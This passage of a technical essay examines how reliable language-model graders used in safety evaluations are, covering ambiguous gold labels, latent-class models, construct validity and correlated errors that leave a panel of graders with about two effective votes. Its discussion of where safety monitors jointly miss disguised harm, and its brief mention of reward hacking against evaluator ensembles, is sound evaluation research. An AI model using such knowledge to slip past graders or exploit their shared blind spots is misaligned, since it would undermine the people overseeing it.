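Pepe and Janes put this problem first among the criticisms of latent-class analysis. The method estimates how accurately a test detects a disease even when the disease has no clinical definition, so the estimates are not well defined either. This objection applies even if conditional independence holds, because a test result can only be an error relative to a true disease status. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimates need a clear clinical definition of the disease.

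Spencer gives the example of a guilty defendant whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove. The correct verdict is "guilty" by the facts and "not guilty" by the legal standard of proof, and both are good definitions of "correct". The choice between them can reverse a comparison of two decision-makers. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty and the evidence proves it, 10 are guilty but the evidence falls short, and 10 are innocent. If a judge convicts the first 90 and a jury convicts only the first 80, the judge is correct more often by the facts, and the jury is correct more often by the legal standard.

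| | "Correct" means what happened | "Correct" means what was proved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's wrongful acquittals | 0 of 90 | 0 of 80 |
| Judge's wrongful convictions | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Jury's wrongful acquittals | 10 of 90 | 0 of 80 |
| Jury's wrongful convictions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |

The judge is perfect by the first definition, and the jury is perfect by the second. Even a film of the crime would not show which definition to use, because that depends on what a verdict is for. Spencer therefore treats the gap between the latent class and the truth as depending partly on intended use, and borrows the idea from educational testing that one test can have many validities. A safety grader could likewise be accurate as a filter for a children's chatbot but inaccurate as a measure of catastrophic risk.

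### What a hundred labels show

Disagreement between human labellers could still come from carelessness alone. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They call the dataset ChaosNLI. For two-thirds of the items, labellers read a short context and judge whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the rest, they choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

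The researchers screened the labellers with unusual care. Applicants had to answer five easy questions correctly, and about 40% of those who tried the first task failed. After that, about one in ten items was a hidden check on which earlier workers had almost all agreed. Anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75% lost access. Accuracy on the checks settled at around 92%.

Much of the disagreement remained. One context describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Of the 100 new labellers, 50 called the statement definitely correct and 50 chose "neither". Another context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labellers had called this definitely correct, which made it the gold label, but 93 of the 100 new labellers chose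 "neither".

Five labels were too few for the headphones item, and collecting more showed that its gold label was wrong. The remaining 7% could be slips, since workers got about 8% of the easy checks wrong. Slips at that rate can't explain the even split on the parachute item, so more labels there would only confirm that people are divided.

Bad gold labels of the first kind were common among contested items. In two of the three source datasets, Nie and colleagues relabelled items on which only three of five original labellers had agreed, and the majority label changed for 25% and 32% of them. These changes affected about 4% and 5% of the full datasets. In the third dataset, which they relabelled completely, 11% of the labels changed, but the original had only one label per item.

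Majority voting treats an evenly divided item and a nearly unanimous one alike. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use the example of an item on which people choose three labels in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The majority label becomes the gold label, and three facts disappear:

- An item with shares of 98%, 1% and 1% gets the same gold label.
- A grader that picks the second label and one that picks the third are equally wrong, although three times as many people would side with the first of them.
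- A grader that picks the majority label counts as fully correct, although 40% of people disagree with it.

A larger panel doesn't restore the lost information if its members all choose the majority label. Li and colleagues measure the squared distance between two sets of shares. By that measure, such a panel would be about as far from the human shares as the labels of two randomly chosen people would be.

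The minority's judgment may matter more to an evaluator than the majority's. If 60% of competent readers consider a response safe and 30% consider it dangerous, a cautious developer might want to hold it back, but a dataset of majority labels lists it as safe.

Items with no single correct answer can also distort the study of graders' errors. Nie and colleagues found that the language models of 2020 were almost perfect on items where people agreed but barely better than chance where they didn't, and that the models' shared errors were mostly on contested items. When people split evenly, the majority label is close to arbitrary, so matching it is weak evidence of skill. Li and colleagues found that 32 graders supplied only about two effective votes on ChaosNLI. Some of this dependence may reflect graders choosing the same defensible answer.

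### Rating indeterminacy and the choice of grader

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label. Most validation studies hide this by using *forced choice*, which requires the rater to pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets (yes, no, or both) but only two forced choices, so forced choice loses information.

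An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models how a forced choice comes about. A rater has a stable response set, the options she would consistently endorse if she took care. A lapse of attention may change it. She then picks one option from the set, perhaps by leaning towards caution. In matrix form,

forced-choice shares = **F** × **E** × response-set shares,

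where **E** contains the probabilities of lapses and **F** the probabilities of picking each option from each response set. If **F** is unknown, infinitely many response-set shares fit the same forced choices.

The researchers summarise **F** with one number, β, the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Leaving lapses aside, if a share *f* of people choose "harmful", the share who consider "harmful" reasonable is

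*f* + β(1 − *f*).

Suppose 60% of people choose "harmful" for a response. If β is 0, then 60% consider that label reasonable, and if β is 0.3, 72% do. A developer that blocks any response at least 70% of people could reasonably call harmful would release this one in the first case and block it in the second. Identical forced-choice labels from humans can therefore come from different situations, a weakness they share with the graders' votes in the first section.

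A forced-choice comparison can make the wrong grader look best. Suppose people accept both "safe" and "harmful" as labels for a batch of borderline responses, but choose "safe" when they have to pick one. Grader X also accepts both labels but picks "harmful", while Grader Y accepts only "safe". Y then agrees with people on every response and X on none, even though only X accepts the same labels they do.

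Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of comments and the fluency of summaries, with nine commercial models as graders. They selected graders by standard agreement measures, then tested how well the selected graders could decide which outputs to suppress and estimate how common a property was. These graders performed up to 31% worse than graders selected by comparing response sets. In the earlier version, which had eight graders, one measure of forced-choice agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo for judging fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of bias. On one language-inference task, however, the grader that ranked first by Cohen's kappa also had the least bias.

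The graders differ in how they resolve indeterminacy. For fluency, their estimated β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The evidence about people is weaker because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume values of β for people, and took them from the range they had estimated for the graders. As a result, the experiments show how much indeterminacy could worsen the choice of grader, but not how much it does in practice.

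Measuring β for people need not take many ratings. In the experiments, 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to choose graders almost as well as complete response sets did. Without ratings in both formats, prediction-powered inference and similar corrections can estimate only the share of responses that people would label harmful if forced to choose, which may differ considerably from the share that people could reasonably call harmful.

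### Whether verdicts follow the concept

Even a well-defined concept is of little use if the graders apply a different one. Researchers call validity in this sense *construct validity*.

When a rubric has several criteria, researchers can partly check whether a grader's overall verdict follows from it, because some formula should then predict the verdict from the criterion scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to four graders comparing answers to the 500 queries of Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark. Each grader scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The paper tried to predict the verdict with a weighted sum of the five scores and with a more flexible formula that included squares and products. The variance left unexplained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about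 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode (71% with it). The criteria also hardly differed from one another, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

Not all of the unexplained variance is noise. Graders were instructed to consider how much each criterion should count in each domain, so a grader that sensibly gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would also depart from any fixed formula. That could plausibly account for the 26%, but is unlikely to account for 90%. The high correlations could also be legitimate, since a better model may be better at everything, although one would expect completeness and conciseness to diverge more often. The study covers one benchmark and models that are now old.

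*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test. A valid grader should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning (*invariance*) and change it when an edit alters that meaning (*construct sensitivity*). Evaluators have often tested invariance, but a grader that always gives the same verdict is also invariant, so construct sensitivity is needed to tell it apart from a good grader.

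The concept in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim sound more certain, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the format, register or word order. Three people independently judged whether each edit made the claim go further, and the analysis included only edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. Seven graders from a separate family of models then scored the claims.

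| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Removing a stated condition | 37.9% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Changing word order (control) | 8.4% |
| Changing register (control) | 5.3% |
| Changing format (control) | 2.9% |

On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the control edits and changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. All seven graders detected wider scope more often than stronger commitment. The low rate for meaningful edits may be partly due to the scale, because people compared the two versions side by side, while a grader's verdict changed only if its score crossed a cut-off. The scale less easily explains the gap between scope and commitment, since people recognised both kinds of edit about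 equally well. A panel of these graders could agree closely on which claims are overstated and still share a concept of overstatement that gives too little weight to a missing "may".

Agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out. Chen and colleagues also built predictors that used only surface features, such as length, and reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The graders Norman and colleagues tested matched a larger share of MT-Bench's labels, so surface features probably don't explain all of that agreement, but some of it may have little to do with the quality of the answers.

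### What a policy can stipulate

A developer can write a definition of "harmful" instead of trying to discover what the word means. Courts do the same when they make the verdict depend on proof, choosing the second column of the table of verdicts above. Anthropic did too when it decided to count partial help as harmful. Once there is a rule, the gold label is the one that a careful reader of the rule would give, and sensitivity has a definite meaning again. Guerdan and colleagues recommend such rules wherever possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

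This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy is meaningless in safety evaluation. It works less well against the claim that borderline cases have no settled answer, because rules have gaps. Chen and colleagues found such a gap while preparing their control edits, some of which were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. In the first batch, 67% of these edits were judged by majority to have changed the claim, largely because the model writing them had inserted phrases such as "as is well known". A filter for such phrases cut the figure to 11%, but agreement between the three annotators didn't improve. One still thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim (32 of 46 cases), while the other two almost never did (3 cases). The instructions didn't cover this. The researchers excluded these edits under a rule, set in advance, that treats a category as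 unmeasurable if people agree on it less than 75% of the time.

A safety team could instead settle the question with a rule and relabel the responses. But each added rule makes the result depend more on the rules, and a rule about one common type of response can change the reported jailbreak rate even when the tested model hasn't changed. A rule can also be precise but poorly chosen. If a policy counted every reply that mentions a chemical quantity as harmful, graders could apply it almost without error, but the resulting rate would not be a useful measure of danger.

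It is also uncertain how many responses in a safety evaluation are indeterminate. ChaosNLI is a poor guide because crowd workers with brief instructions have more left to interpret than experts with a detailed policy. Many responses are clear under any sensible definition. For example, a grader that passes a working recipe for a nerve agent has made an error, even under the fourth position.

### What a latent class means

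A latent-class model has no access to a policy, so if the graders share a concept of harm, the latent class reflects that concept. The estimated "sensitivity" is then the rate at which a grader flags items that the panel as a whole tends to label harmful.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses about drug use give specific details about injection, and 40 of those 100 are harm-reduction advice. Three graders have learned to react to these details, and each independently flags 90% of the responses that contain them and 2% of the rest. One policy prohibits all such details, and another allows them in harm-reduction advice.

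| | Latent-class model | Policy that prohibits all details | Policy that allows harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 5.7% |
| Share of a grader's flags that are correct | 83% | 83% | 50% |

The model's estimates are exactly right under the first policy. Under the second, they overstate prevalence by two-thirds, and half of each grader's flags are false alarms. The votes are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to read some of the flagged responses to learn which concept the graders share.

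Some conclusions hold under more than one definition of the truth. Spencer estimates how often juries convict defendants who should go free, and he treats that estimate as optimistic no matter how the correct verdict is defined, provided that the conditions for his bounds hold.

Researchers sometimes use a latent class to define a condition. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* describes sepsis as having no real gold standard and compares it to intelligence, fear and trust, which psychologists can only measure indirectly. It aims to construct a usable diagnosis from several imperfect indicators. Pepe and Janes tried the same approach on their hearing data, but they could tell how poorly the resulting rule worked only because they had an independent measurement. The sepsis researchers had no such measurement, so they planned to check whether the tests predicted death within 28 days.

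## How far language-model graders err together

Votes alone can't show how often all the graders on a panel get the same response wrong, but researchers can measure this on datasets with gold labels. They usually summarise the result as the number of *effective votes*, meaning how many graders with independent errors would carry as much information as the panel. In the best-known measurement, a panel of nine leading models had about two effective votes.

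### From error correlation to effective votes

A grader's error score on an item is 1 if its label differs from the gold label and 0 if it matches. The *error correlation* of two graders is the correlation between their error scores over all items. It is 0 if one grader's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same items.

Suppose *k* graders each have error variance *v*, and every pair has error correlation φ. The variance of their average score is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

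variance of the average = [*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)φ*v*] / *k*² = (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

For *m* independent graders, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for clustered samples. Ten people from one village usually tell a pollster less than ten people from ten villages. For nine graders with a mean error correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

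More graders add little. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

| Graders | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The derivation assumes that all graders have the same error variance. It also concerns the average of their errors, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

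For two graders, the correlation determines the share of items that both get wrong, the quantity that agreement statistics leave open. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the relation

both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)],

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the graders' error rates. Two graders that each err on 10% of items would both be wrong on 1% of them if their errors were independent, and on 4.5% at a correlation of 0.391. Halving the correlation would lower that to 2.8%, and halving both error rates instead would lower it to 2.1%. Accurate graders can therefore share few errors even if their errors are strongly correlated.

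### Nine graders on language inference

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now superseded. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. The MNLI and SNLI parts ask whether a statement is correct given a short text, and the AlphaNLI part asks which of two explanations is better. The gold label was the one most of the 100 people chose. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

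| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent-voting benchmark | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row estimates how accurate the majority vote would be if the same graders erred at the same rates but independently. On the ChaosNLI datasets, the simulation works as follows:

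1. Divide the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed.
2. Within each group, count how often each grader gives each label for each gold label.
3. For every item, draw one vote per grader at random from these rates, independently of the other graders, and take the majority.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often the majority matches the gold label.

On MNLI, the individual graders were right 64% to 72% of the time. A panel of nine similarly accurate graders with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel scored 72.0%, hardly better than its best member.

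The errors were heavily concentrated on the same items. All nine graders were right on 290 MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently at their overall rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and almost certainly never all wrong. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. An evaluator who treated unanimous verdicts as settled would therefore be wrong on about one in 11 of them. Kohli calculates that if errors were independent, the figure would be about one in 5,000.

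Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the number of effective votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the graders to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.456 and a panel accuracy of 69.2%.

### How much item difficulty explains

Graders can err together without sharing a blind spot. If some items are hard for every grader, errors will cluster on those items even if the graders err independently at each level of difficulty. The three groups in the simulation allow for this, and Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to difficulty. With ten groups, the figure rises to 13.5%. Across the three ChaosNLI datasets, 66% to 87% of the gap remains unexplained.

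A second test shuffled each grader's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserved the error rates and the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between graders. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the observed value.

Both tests measure difficulty by human disagreement, which is a weakness because some items may be easy for people but hard for language models. The tests would leave errors on those items unexplained. A measure based on the graders' own failures would explain more. At the extreme, it would explain every error, but only because "difficult" would then mean that graders tend to fail the item together.

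Graders may err together because some responses are harder to grade or because the graders share a blind spot. The distinction has limited importance for an evaluator, because the panel misses the same responses either way. Both causes also violate the conditional independence that latent-class models assume.

For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each of the same items and calculated 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the graders' figures. But the comparison favours people, because the gold label is the majority view of the same population. If most people make the same mistake, it becomes the gold label and can't count as a shared human error, while every grader that avoids it is marked wrong. The calculation also treats the labellers as interchangeable and doesn't follow the same ten people from item to item.

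### What weighted voting recovers

If some graders are better than others, a weighted vote might make up for part of the lost independence. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene algorithm and a vote that weighted each grader by its accuracy on other items that had gold labels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
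| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The largest improvement, by Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, closed about a tenth of the gap to the independent-voting benchmark. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote, the kind of failure that sceptics of latent-class models predict. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 percentage points.

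Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel is too strong if it means that no weighting can do much better than a majority. Giving all the weight to the best grader would close nearly half of the gap on SNLI, but an evaluator needs gold labels to know which grader is best.

A panel with few effective votes can still outperform all of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 grader configurations whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.36. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every individual grader.

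### Why the effective size depends on the target

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This larger, newer panel still had only about two effective votes. The formula gives a mean error correlation between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than in the panel of nine. All 32 graders were wrong on 38 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 AlphaNLI items.

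They also asked how many randomly chosen people the panel was worth, and the answer depended on what they compared.

| What the measure compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong against one gold label (effective votes) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance from the human label shares | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Variety of errors | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The *distance* measure compares the panel's share of votes for each label with the share of people who chose that label. On MNLI, one random person's label has an average squared distance of about 0.454 from the human shares, and the pooled labels of *m* people have an average of 0.454/*m*. The panel's squared distance was 0.197, which matches the pooled labels of 2.3 people. This number can exceed the number of effective votes because the two measures have different targets. A grader that sides with a large minority of people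 is wrong against the gold label, but it may bring the panel's shares closer to the human ones.

The *variety* measure describes how many different patterns the graders' errors follow. Its formula resembles the one for effective votes but averages the squares of the correlations, which are smaller than the correlations. If nine graders all had a correlation of 0.391 with one another, the square would be 0.153 and the result would be 4.05 instead of 2.18. On MNLI, changing the formula alone raises the 32-grader figure from 1.97 to 3.54. Replacing the single gold label with the full human shares raises it to 4.23, and converting it into a number of people hardly changes it.

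All three measures put the panel far below 32, but they suit different purposes. Effective votes are the right measure for an evaluator who labels each response by majority vote. The distance measure is the right one for estimating what share of the public would find a response offensive. Variety alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues construct two panels of four graders, and the panel with 14% more variety, before conversion into people, has a 25% larger squared error.

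The number of effective votes is also an average over all items, which can hide what one extra vote would contribute. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven graders judge 3,241 computer programs without running them, then replaced one randomly chosen grader's vote with the result of a partial software test. The number of effective votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but expected accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All of the improvement came from the 16% of programs on which the panel had split four to three, because changing a single vote can't change any other result.

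### When the gold labels are wrong

Nobody can calculate a panel's effective votes without gold labels. In the earlier example of disguised harm, the same votes from three graders were compatible with either 200 or 300 harmful responses. If 200 are harmful, the error correlation is 0.015 and the panel has 2.9 effective votes. If 300 are, the correlation is 0.35 and the panel has 1.8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an error common to all graders shifts their average score without causing any disagreement. The correlation of 0.35 is close to those in Kohli's panel, so the sceptics' example doesn't require unusually dependent errors.

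Relying on gold labels creates a different problem, because a wrong one looks like a shared error. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of programs, points out that such a label is wrong for every model at once. Even a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Suppose nine graders err independently on 10% of yes-or-no items, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong. Each grader will appear wrong on 90% of the mislabelled items. The measured error correlation will be 0.25, and the nine graders will seem to have only three effective votes.

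Benchmarks do contain such labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that newer benchmarks had carried over from their source data, and items with no stable best answer. The number of human labels also matters. When Li and colleagues estimated the human shares from 5 labels per item instead of 100, the variety measure on MNLI fell from 4.24 to 3.35. The graders' answers were the same, but sampling error in the human shares shifted every grader's apparent error in the same direction.

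Many of the MNLI labels are disputed. Of the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. But disputed labels don't account for most of the dependence. When Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30.

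Studies whose gold labels don't rest on opinion also find correlated errors. Shu's gold labels came from running each program against a full set of tests, which can still miss bugs, and the graders' mean error correlation was 0.28. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models claims known to be true or false, such as that one number is larger than another. On false claims, the average error correlation between two models was 0.25, which would make nine graders worth three independent ones. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), graders predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two graders agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the actual results.

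A correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 is therefore a reasonable estimate for tasks with clear answers, and at that level a panel of any size has at most 3.3 to 4 effective votes. The correlation on RewardBench was higher, at 0.44. The graders made few errors there, so a small number of wrong gold labels could have raised the correlation considerably, but the panel may also have shared more blind spots.

### From language inference to safety grading

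None of these datasets consists of chatbot responses that experts have labelled harmful or safe. The closest is a set of 1,000 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least 50 people, on which Li and colleagues tested a different panel of 32 graders. The panel had 1.68 effective votes (an error correlation of about 0.58), fewer than on any of the language-inference tasks. However, the researchers drew equal numbers of comments from five levels of human opinion, so many of the comments were borderline. If the graders were all somewhat stricter, or all somewhat more lenient, than the public, they would be wrong together on those comments without missing anything obvious to people.

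A common offset of this kind occurs in grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. All four gave lower scores on average than people did on six of seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers. To allow for the offset, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong score to other items with the same human score. At that rate, the models would have repeated 50% of Jev's most confident errors, but they repeated 96%. This is strong evidence that the graders share errors beyond a common offset, although people had also disagreed on most of these items.

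Most studies of safety graders have not measured error correlation. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, a majority vote of five models agreed slightly less well with human consensus labels. Correlated errors could explain this, but so could one or two weak models. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety graders on responses to adversarial prompts and found a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23. This low agreement doesn't show that the graders' errors were independent, because they may have had different thresholds for borderline responses and still missed the same disguised harm. The study used the panel's majority as the correct label, so an error shared by most of the graders would count as a correct answer.

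To find out how far graders err together on safety evaluations, researchers would need responses from real evaluations, including a random sample of those that every grader passed. Experts who can recognise the harm would have to label these responses under a written policy, without seeing the graders' votes. Where every grader contradicts the expert, a second expert should review the response blind, mixed in with others, to estimate how many of the apparent shared errors are mistakes in the first expert's labels. Researchers should calculate error correlations separately for harmful and safe responses, since a figure for the whole set would mostly reflect the safe ones.

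The number of harmful responses need not be very large, since Kohli's estimate became stable after 200 to 300 items. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 80% and experts have identified 300 harmful responses. If the graders err independently, both will miss about 12 of them. If their error correlation is 0.391, both will miss about 31, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Labelling is still expensive when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, experts would have to label about 15,000 randomly sampled responses to find 300 harmful ones, so researchers would need to sample flagged responses more heavily and weight the results to correct for it.

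## Whether shared training data inflates agreement

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so researchers often attribute graders' shared errors to shared training data. That explanation combines three claims that need different evidence. Votes and gold labels are enough to show that graders agree more than their accuracy warrants, and the panel of nine graders with about two effective votes is one of several examples. To show that related graders agree more than unrelated ones, researchers have to compare pairs of similar accuracy. To show that training data is the cause, they need an experiment that changes only the data, because two models from one developer usually share their architecture and post-training too. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

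### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong. They then used regression to estimate how this rate varies with the models' characteristics.

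| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Wrong answers that match | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of coming from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

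On Helm, accuracy has a much larger effect than sharing a developer. The regression controls for company, so the effect of accuracy also applies to accurate models from different companies. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and sharing a developer made no statistically clear difference.

The random baseline is probably too low. It treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, but test writers try to include wrong options that look right. If three-quarters of wrong answers on Helm fell on one option per question, two models that erred independently would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. People taking the same test might match nearly as often, but the study has no human comparison. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no graders, because two graders that are both wrong always give the same answer.

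Developers' names don't reliably show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. An evaluator who put both on a panel because they came from different companies would in effect have one grader.

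### How a grader overrates weaker models

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A tested model then gains credit for each wrong answer that matches the grader's, and loses credit for each right answer where the grader is wrong. If *c* is the share of their joint errors that match, the net effect is

overrating = (1 + *c*) × (share both get wrong) − (grader's error rate).

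Suppose a grader marks answers correct when they match its own, and it is right on 80% of questions while the tested model is right on 60%. If they err independently and choose among three wrong options at random, both are wrong on 8% of questions. The model gains 2.7 points where their wrong answers match and loses 12 where only the grader is wrong, so it scores 50.7%, below its true accuracy. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions and 60% of those errors match, the model gains 9 points, loses 5, and scores 64%. A stronger model that is right on 90% of questions and errs only where the grader does, with the same match rate, gains 6 points, loses 10, and scores 86%. With these correlated errors, the grader measures a true gap of 30 points between the models as 22.

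The results on Helm followed this pattern. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The effect is less direct for a safety grader with a rubric, because it doesn't answer the user's question itself. It would still arise when the verdict depends on knowledge, such as whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

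### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. Kappa derives chance agreement from how often each label occurs, whereas CAPA derives it from accuracy. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has *k* options,

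chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1).

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly (*p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.8) would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42. For yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA is Cohen's kappa applied to the graders' error scores, and it equals the correlation between their errors if both err equally often.

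Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects quality, since better models also tend to resemble good graders. With multiple-choice accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine graders. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control, because a model may be better or worse at writing answers than at choosing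 them.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. They say they have not established causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### Graders from the same provider

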